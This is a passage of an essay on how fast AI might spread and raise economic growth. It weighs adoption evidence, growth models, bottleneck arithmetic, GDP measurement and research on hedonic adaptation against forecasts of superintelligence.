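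Regulation slows adoption even where AI is reliable. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. If a treatment takes 5 years to discover and 12 to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total from 17 years to 12. But governments can relax these rules when they consider something urgent. In 2020 they paid for Covid vaccine trials in advance and let the stages overlap, and the first vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year.

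Organisations also have to change how they work, which is the closest parallel to the factories. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divides software engineering roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a finished product that somebody is accountable for. AI now writes most of the code. Even if it did so instantly, engineers would still have two-thirds of their work left, so they could finish at most 50 percent more projects. Narayanan says they have finished fewer than that because the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved. This limit will weaken if AI takes over those parts as well. At OpenAI, agents already complete most analysis and communication tasks without help.

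Models have already learned from most of the text on the internet, and Narayanan argues that they now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. This also slows the spread of AI, because people are slow to adopt products until they improve, which happens only after people use them.

AI is less useful in practice than its test scores suggest, which makes all these limits easy to overlook. People who judge AI by its scores will therefore expect it to spread faster than it does.

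### Where is the growth?

Hanania accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him. He asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

More than a billion people use AI, and nearly half of American workers do, but Narayanan's slides from 2025 put generative AI use at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours, and the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both ends of these ranges imply that an hour of work is about 25 percent more productive with AI. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would raise output once, by about 25 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Models have improved since 2025, so the gain per hour has probably risen. Explosive growth would require a gain many times larger, or AI that works without people.

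Companies had seen little effect from AI by early 2026. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 80 percent of firms in a National Bureau of Economic Research survey said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent of employees told the pollster Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as three months earlier. Altman said that AI's spread felt "surprisingly slow". By November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, was calling AI adoption so normal that it was boring.

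National statistics show a similar pattern. American labour productivity grew faster than usual in 2025, but as of July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators still showed no break from trend in productivity or output. Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss, observed in May that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and the number of radiologists has grown.

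The clearest sign of disruption is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

| Workers | Change in employment |
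|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if they had kept pace with their peers, so the gap is 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

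Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Interest rates are an unlikely explanation, because the gap kept widening long after they peaked, and it remains when the technology industry is left out. The Stanford institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. But several other studies have found no widespread job losses in the most exposed occupations.

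If AI did cause most of the gap, employers changed whom they hire within four years, much faster than factories changed their layout. But total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew, and the change is far smaller than the superintelligence perspective predicts. Hanania's question is good evidence against anyone who expected a transformed economy by 2026, but weaker evidence about 2040. Someone who asked the same question about electric motors in 1899, twenty years before the boom, would have found almost no growth.

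### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

The simplest reason to expect AI to spread faster is that it is software, so a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they say release is only one step, and removing the delay in releasing products has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, then took about another year to reach 200 million. But AI has since grown to more than a billion users, so that early slowdown didn't last.

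A rough comparison also suggests that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Less than three years after ChatGPT came out, people were using generative AI in up to 3.5 percent of their working hours. Seventeen years after Edison's power station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. But the two shares measure different things, and starting to use a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory to run on electric motors.

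AI may also help companies adopt it. An agent can read a company's manuals, write software to connect its old databases, and teach the staff to use the new system, whereas electric motors did not help redesign factories. Such help would shorten the stages of adoption that depend on skilled labour, but would do less for those that depend on permission or on someone being accountable for mistakes.

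If AI could do whole jobs, a company might not have to redesign its work, because the AI could learn the existing way of doing things as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate tasks rather than jobs, because each job combines many tasks and people move to those that remain. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that AI will probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be capable enough to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what AI can't do.

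New companies could also replace old ones that fail to adapt. Yascha Mounk suggested to Narayanan in the Persuasion interview that companies built around AI from the start might need much less human judgement. If such companies had 1 percent of an industry's sales and their share grew by 50 percent a year, they would need almost ten years to reach half. If their share doubled every year, they would need less than six.

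These replies make it plausible that AI will spread in one or two decades rather than four. For AI to transform the whole economy within two or three years, it would have to do entire jobs reliably, and governments would have to allow it to.

Harmful uses of AI could spread faster than beneficial ones, though. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone using AI for a cyberattack doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator first. The argument for slow diffusion therefore does little to address worries about misuse.

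### Common ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came out two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology" and describes AI that automates its own development and rapidly becomes superintelligent. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where the two sides agree. Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, only faster and more cheaply.

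Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail at simple jobs, such as booking a flight to Paris, at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

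Their forecasts for strong AGI remained far apart. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also disagreed about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory alone. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it could not, because strong AGI would need a long feedback loop with the real world.

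Both sides agreed that AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029, but an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is evidence against their shared view of AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how AI spreads.

Narayanan has since changed his view slightly. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, though they acknowledged that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said it was achievable in the laboratory and that people should take it seriously. He now presents the framework as correct unless something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He doubts it would, because improving its own speed and efficiency wouldn't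 make AI creative or enable it to finish a clinical trial or change a law.

He also argues that today's models are already capable of transforming the economy, and that people will remove the remaining barriers over a couple of decades even if the models never improve again. If he is right about the timing, and AI doubles what the economy can produce over twenty years, growth would rise from 3 percent a year to about 6.6 percent. To keep growth at 15 percent for those twenty years, AI would have to multiply output about ninefold.

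## How fast could AI make the economy grow?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about thirty points. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected many of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. In Cunningham's chart, as Asterisk describes it, almost all the economists expect AI to add less than three points a year, while people in the AI industry expect much more.

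The forecasters also assume that AI will take over very different amounts of work. The table compares estimates from Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI, taking ordinary growth to be 2 percent a year.

| Forecast | What AI takes over | Growth a year | Economy after ten years at that rate (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | Nothing | 2% | 1.22 |
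| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | 2.07% | 1.23 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Up to a quarter of current work | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Every task within 20 years | 18% | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Most tasks within 20 years | 30% | 14 |

The economists Korinek and Suh get explosive growth because the machines in their model learn to do everything. The Epoch AI figure also comes from a model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect America to grow that fast over the next ten years. According to that model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, more than thirty times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026.

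### How much richer in fifteen years?

Growth rates are hard to judge by feel. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) suggest estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate from that. Doubling output in that time requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent a year, and another fifteen years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, which would make the economy four to eight times as large in fifteen years.

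If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level of output. If output grew 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by the fifteenth year, and almost 25 percent a year to rise tenfold.

Moll and Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet money against 15 percent and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Thinking about the level of output rather than its growth rate guards against careless extrapolation, but it relies on intuitions formed in economies growing at about 2 percent. Few people would have guessed beforehand that China's output would rise about tenfold in the 25 years after 1980. But Chinese companies could adopt inventions that richer countries had already made. Rich countries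 have no such stock of unused ideas, and people disagree about whether AI could supply one.

### Acemoglu's sum

Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest in the table and the easiest to check. He started with one study's finding that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy. Another study found that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumed AI would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving for the whole economy is about 0.7 percent, spread over ten years. He put it at 0.71 percent in an early draft and 0.66 percent in a later version. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early studies had tested AI on easy tasks.

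The result depends heavily on inputs that date from 2023 and 2024. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own estimates of the inputs into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. If AI could affect half of all tasks, companies automated 80 percent of those, and labour costs in them fell by half, the formula would give about 11 percent over ten years. Even if AI did every task and labour cost nothing, it would give only about 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. The method counts what companies save on the work they already do, so it leaves out new products and faster research. It is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a modest tool, but not to judge whether explosive growth is possible.

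Expansión's *Economistas y premios Nobel piden crear nuevas políticas ante el impacto económico* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Acemoglu and three other Nobel laureates backed a statement calling for more research on AI's economic effects and for governments to start building policies now. Korinek, one of its organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. Acemoglu's signature shows that he takes disruption seriously, but it doesn't commit him to a higher growth forecast.

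### Machines that build machines

A baker with one oven gains a lot from a second oven but very little from a tenth, because there is still only one baker. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is why an economy can't keep growing just by adding machines and buildings. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, doubling both raises output by only 26 percent.

This limit disappears if machines can also do the baker's job. A second automatic bakery then doubles the bread, and if machines can build bakeries too, the economy can keep doubling by copying itself. Moll and Imas stress that nothing in standard growth theory rules this out. They can produce explosive growth by putting ordinary-looking numbers into a model they teach to undergraduates.

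The speed of growth depends on how much each machine produces. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that $100 of capital produces about $40 of output a year, that people invest a fifth of output, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If machines did all the work but $100 of capital still produced only $40, people would invest $8, of which $5 would replace worn-out machines. The economy would then grow by 3 percent a year, which is not unusual. If the same capital produced twice as much, growth would be 11 percent, and if it produced four times as much, 27 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are cheap and productive as well as able to do everything.

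Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that doubling all the workers and capital should double output, because people could set up a copy of every workplace. Ideas don't need copying, since any number of people can use the same idea, such as a programming language, at once. If an automated economy doubled its machines and also had better ideas, its output would therefore more than double, and its growth would speed up.

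Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, has considered how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason to think that evolution found the fastest possible method. Growth that fast is far outside anything economists have measured. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* points out that the further a model is taken from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that one of its simplifications matters.

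### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly reply that it will be a long time before machines do everything, and that until then the work left to people will hold back the rest. For example, if AI instantly does nine weeks of a ten-week research project, the project still takes a week, so it is only ten times faster.

An economy whose elasticity of substitution is 0.5 behaves in exactly this way. If AI makes a share s of it infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). That is 1.25 for a fifth of the economy, 2 for half and 10 for nine-tenths. For any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti give the general formula:

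new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no limit |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 | no limit |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no limit |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | no limit |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti put the pay for all work that people could do from a computer at about a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

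If the elasticity is 1, abundant goods can make up for scarce ones without limit. Output would rise 16-fold if a fifth of the economy became a million times as productive, and 63-fold if it became a billion times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could never rise by more than a quarter, however productive that fifth became.

The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that people whose work AI takes over don't find other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, automating half the economy at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise output fourfold rather than twofold. Automation alone would double it, and having twice as many workers on the remaining tasks would double it again. Automating nine-tenths would raise output a hundredfold. Few programmers could become good nurses or electricians within a year, so the formula is a better guide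 to the first years of rapid automation than to the following decades.

There is some evidence that the elasticity is below 1. One study that Jones and Tonetti cite estimates the elasticity, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, at about 0.4 to 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones also points to computing. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years. He suggests that electricity, antibiotics and computers may have kept growth from slowing.

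This record is good evidence about technologies that left people with plenty to do, but weaker evidence about machines that could do the remaining work as well. Given time, people also find ways round a scarce step, such as building houses in factories when bricklayers are expensive, so the elasticity is probably higher over thirty years than over five.

### Where the money goes

When one part of the economy becomes very productive, spending shifts towards whatever is still scarce. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between two halves of the economy is 0.5, and AI makes one half ten times as productive. Output rises by 82 percent, but that half's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Another tenfold improvement adds only about 9 percent to output and cuts the share to 1 percent.

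Economists call the effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used concerts as an example. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's time, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents a model in which this effect keeps growth steady even when machines do almost every task.

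The same effect lowers a common estimate of the gain from AI. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford economist argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, about a fifth of the American economy, and that this would raise total output by only 20 percent. That figure is the value of the extra output at old prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, those prices would fall and the gain would be about 11 percent.

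Quiggin says that for decades the elasticity of demand for computing has been so close to 1 that spending on information technology has remained a roughly constant share of the economy. He expects AI to take over the economy only if superintelligent agents become a reality. This seems right, because an agent that could do any job would compete for the money companies now spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on computers.

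### Five conditions

Moll and Imas think five conditions must all hold for double-digit growth to arrive soon. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, which the slow spread of earlier technologies makes doubtful. Moll and Imas also reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers, because today's AI, unlike new workers, often can't move to whichever job is short of staff.

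People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift to messy jobs, scarce materials, and services that people buy partly because another person provides them. This is the cost disease again, and it seems the most serious of the five obstacles, because it would remain even if companies adopted AI immediately.

Growth requires people to buy the output and companies to invest in producing it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Imas, discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that a mass-market economy must eventually decline if automation takes away its customers' wages. The worry has some basis, since wages fall by about 85 percent in Korinek and Suh's main scenario. But the income from automated production goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes that governments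 give to other people. If the owners saved the money and companies saw no reason to invest, growth would suffer and the economy could fall into a deep slump, though a government could do a lot to prevent it.

The fourth condition is that AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging a single link can be very costly. The table's arithmetic supports this. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software adds 2 percent to output, but an attack that cut the supply of software by 90 percent would reduce output by 15 percent.

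Finally, AI would have to automate research, so that technology improved explosively. Growth could reach 27 percent without automated research if machines did all the work and were four times as productive as today's capital. But it is hard to see how machines would become that productive without extensive research, much of it with physical materials.

A list like this makes explosive growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions aren't independent. AI that could automate research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely. Five conditions that each had a 70 percent chance would all hold only 17 percent of the time if they were independent, but more often if they were linked in this way.

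### Slow explosions

Jones and Tonetti's model is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the bottleneck argument. In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, all essential, and people or machines can do each one. A company switches to machines once they become cheaper than people. Research also consists of such tasks, so automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and fitted the rest of their model to American history. To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when companies automated them, a step they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In their model, most past growth came from moving more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth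 in total factor productivity would have been lost.

They then ran two simulations of the future. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business. In the second, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster, as they have in the computer industry.

| In the long run | Speed of past business | Speed of the computer industry |
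|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises much faster, then falls |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth heads very slowly for 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

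At the speed of past business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The three long-run cases look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist couldn't tell from the growth figures which one was coming. At the speed of the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

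In the model, whether growth eventually explodes depends on how much a larger economy raises later income per person, through new ideas and better machines. If an economy that is 1 percent larger eventually makes each person more than 1 percent richer, every round of growth is bigger than the last. Jones and Tonetti estimate this figure at 0.95 percent for the business sector in the past and about 2 percent for the computer industry. Growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than roughly 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical rate was about 1.7 percent, but that estimate comes from asking ChatGPT, so nobody can say which side of the threshold the economy is on. The model's prediction about timing is much firmer, because even an economy above the threshold takes decades to get through its bottlenecks.

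Jones's growth projections have risen as he has revised his simulations. In a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he projected 13 percent growth in 2040 on the faster path, up from 9.6 percent in March. Head Topics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial* reports that at a conference at Brown University he presented moderate simulations in which growth reaches 3.2 percent in 2050 and 4.8 percent in 2075, with no explosion until about 2150. Jones had recently joined Anthropic. In May he also said he expected AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

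Some readers think even the faster path is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones does. Companies would also have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks holding them back. If electricians became the scarcest workers in an otherwise automated economy, a robot that could rewire a house would be very valuable. Jones and Tonetti, however, give examples of work that people may go on doing for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

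### If machines could do everything

Full automation, including robots, would remove the human bottleneck. Trammell complains that economists often vaguely mention bottlenecks in response, even when told to assume that robots can do everything people do. Trammell expects licensing rules to slow adoption for a while, but thinks some country would eventually let the robots work.

Natural resources would still be limited. People might also want things that machines can't make more of, such as unspoilt beaches, historical objects or the company of other people. Trammell thinks there is about a one in three chance that something of this kind permanently keeps the growth rate from rising more than tenfold. Even if machines do everything, Trammell gives a one in four chance that the rate never rises more than tenfold, because of how statisticians measure growth. Overall, that makes an even chance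 that growth never exceeds about ten times today's rate.

Many economists began to take explosive growth more seriously in 2026. According to Head Topics, scepticism among economists has fallen sharply in a few months, and most of those who study the subject systematically now regard it as a viable scenario. However, surveys suggest that few economists expect explosive growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reports forecasts by economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the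 Forecasting Research Institute's summary, and expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year if it happened.

That is a surprisingly small effect. Twenty years of growth at 3.5 percent instead of 2 would make output 34 percent higher. At an elasticity of 0.5, fully automating a quarter of the economy would be enough, even if none of the displaced workers found another job. The economists must therefore expect either that very tight bottlenecks would remain or that companies would leave most of these abilities unused for a long time. Their reasons included slow adoption and limits on infrastructure. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

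### Would GDP show it?

Even a growth explosion might not show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. To calculate GDP growth after inflation, statisticians average the growth of each good, giving more weight to the goods on which people spend more. Trammell's example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the supply of concerts grows by 1 percent a year. People now have all the food they had before and music as well, but measured growth falls. When concerts make up a fifth of spending, growth is 4.2 percent, and when they make up four-fifths, it is 1.8 percent.

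AI could make a vast range of goods practically free, and so change the world beyond recognition, without speeding up GDP growth. Copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already practically free and unlimited, but this didn't make the economy explode, because people spent their money on new books instead. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but spending always moves on to newer goods that are still scarce, so GDP grows at a constant rate.

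This argument makes explosive growth a less reliable test for a singularity. Growth of 15 percent a year would still be strong evidence of a break, but growth of 4 percent would be weaker evidence against one. The argument doesn't support forecasts of explosive GDP growth, and it gives little support to claims that AI has already transformed the economy, since the people making them would need to name the new goods. Trammell thinks no single figure can replace GDP. He suggests using energy use to measure how fast civilisation is using up the resources within its reach, and a combination of interest rates and the value people place on staying alive to measure how well off they are.

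## Would human life still be recognisable?

Even explosive growth would not settle whether human life would feel different, the question deBoer takes up in his "mundane universe" argument. He expects that, whatever AI does, we will still sort the recycling, wait for the bus and look for a credit card with a slightly better points scheme. He gives three reasons: the laws of physics will always confine us, everyone will die, and people adapt until extraordinary things seem ordinary.

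### Physical limits

In deBoer's view, nothing will ever travel faster than light, nobody will settle other stars, and no AI will produce free energy. Limits like these count against the grander visions, or at least mean they would take longer. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a speed deBoer thinks is almost certainly out of reach, a ship would need about a million years to cross the galaxy. But none of the three claims in the superintelligence perspective requires new physics, and neither did farming or industry. Machines would not have to break any of these limits to do all the world's research and run all its companies.

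deBoer also rules out uploading. He calls it a dualist fantasy, because it treats consciousness as something separate from the body that produces it. The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, reads Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in the same way, as writers who value the mind and see the body as a drag on it. Their own argument is that a person is a pattern in the brain, so a good enough copy would be the same person. That doesn't require a soul, since software depends on hardware and can still run on more than one machine. It is harder to see how a copy would save anybody's life, because the original could carry on beside it and die as usual. Forecasts of superintelligence don't depend on uploading, so they lose nothing if deBoer is right.

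### Death

deBoer is surely right that we will all die, but death can remain while its timing changes enormously. His own traveller found the America of 1960 utterly transformed, though people there still died. Americans in their twenties die at a rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate, people would live for another 1,000 years on average, and half would die within about 700. Marriage, careers, inheritance and prison sentences could hardly stay as they are.

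Nobody knows how to treat ageing so that people live decades longer, and the sceptics' argument that new technology spreads slowly is especially strong here. An AI might propose a treatment in an afternoon, but showing that it adds thirty years to life could take decades, unless researchers found a reliable early sign that it worked. deBoer expects life expectancy to rise anyway. His claim that people will still die would be true whether they lived to 80 or 800, so it is of little use for forecasting.

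### Do people adapt to everything?

deBoer compares happiness to a thermostat. Falling in love raises it and going to prison lowers it, but people slowly drift back towards their usual level. Technology loses its charm even faster. The Nintendo 64 felt revolutionary to him, while many people find the far more powerful PlayStation 5 Pro underwhelming.

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued in 1971 that people judge each new thing against what they are used to, so a gain soon becomes the new normal. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study in which lottery winners were only slightly happier than other people, and accident victims who had lost the use of their legs were less unhappy than one might expect. A chapter in Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) points out that the samples were small, the winnings were modest,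 the researchers questioned people only once, and nobody replicated the result. From the early 2000s, researchers followed the same people for many years. According to Luhmann and Intelisano's *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (2018), these studies led psychologists to revise their view, because they found that most people's well-being is stable but lasting changes do happen.

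| Event | What happens to satisfaction with life |
|---|---|
| Losing a job | It falls sharply and stays low until the person finds another |
| Finding a partner | It rises by about half a point out of ten and stays higher |
| Becoming disabled | It falls, and often doesn't fully recover |
| Moving from a shack to a prefabricated house | It rises, then falls back within about 28 months |

DeBoer's best example, the house, comes from an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave houses to randomly chosen families living in shelters of cardboard and tin. The families remained much more satisfied with their housing, but this stopped affecting how they rated their lives as a whole. Many of the goods that AI makes cheap may likewise affect how people rate their lives only for a time.

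The best evidence on large sums of money comes from Sweden. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The gain was small, since even $500,000 would raise life satisfaction by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero.

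A lottery win also makes one person richer than the neighbours, whereas explosive growth could make the neighbours richer too. Average happiness within a country doesn't consistently rise as its income grows, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* identifies adaptation as a key part of the explanation. deBoer's thermostat may therefore fit a general boom better than a lottery win.

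Researchers still disagree about whether people fully adapt to some losses. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used twenty waves of German data and could not rule out complete adaptation to divorce or the death of a spouse. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* associates both events with lasting changes in well-being. The two papers agree that unemployment does lasting harm, at least for men in the German data. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), which followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years, found that people didn't fully recover even after they went back to work. According to Replication Index, studies with better controls did not reproduce that result.

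Some of the adaptation that surveys record may not be real. Someone who rates life at 7 both before and after a great improvement may now expect more of a 7. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* concludes that such rescaling may have led researchers to overestimate how far and how fast people adapt. But people do underestimate how much they will adapt. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared people's forecasts of their satisfaction with their actual satisfaction five years later. After events such as widowhood, disability and marriage, the forecasts were wrong at least partly because people hadn't foreseen that they would adapt. Anyone who imagines how wonderful or dreadful life with superintelligence would feel is probably exaggerating, as deBoer suspects.

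### Is happiness the right test?

Even if deBoer is right that people will be about as content in 2060 as they are now, the human condition could still have changed by then, because people who live in very different ways already report similar levels of satisfaction. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites, most with cash incomes below about $1,000 a year. Interviewees rated their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average, and four sites averaged above 8, as high as in the richest countries.

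Some of the Hadza of Tanzania still live by hunting and gathering. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) compared answers to the same four questions from 145 Hadza and 156 Poles, and found the Hadza happier by about 1.25 standard deviations. The Poles all came from one provincial town, and the two groups used the scale slightly differently. Other Indigenous societies have reported less happiness. *Happy just because* found that 474 adults in three of them were only slightly above neutral on average.

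These surveys show that people can be content with or without hospitals, factories and wages. We can't infer from them whether farming and industry made people happier, because today's foragers are not our ancestors. Whatever their effect on happiness, farming and industry changed who people worked for, how many of their children survived, how large their communities were and what they believed.

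Research on disability suggests why a large change can seem normal to people born after it. Replication Index reports that people born with a mobility disability are more satisfied with their lives than people who acquire one, even decades after acquiring it. People born with the disability form their idea of a good life around it. Children who grow up with superintelligence might likewise find nothing missing, while their parents still mourn the world before it.

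### What would count as a change?

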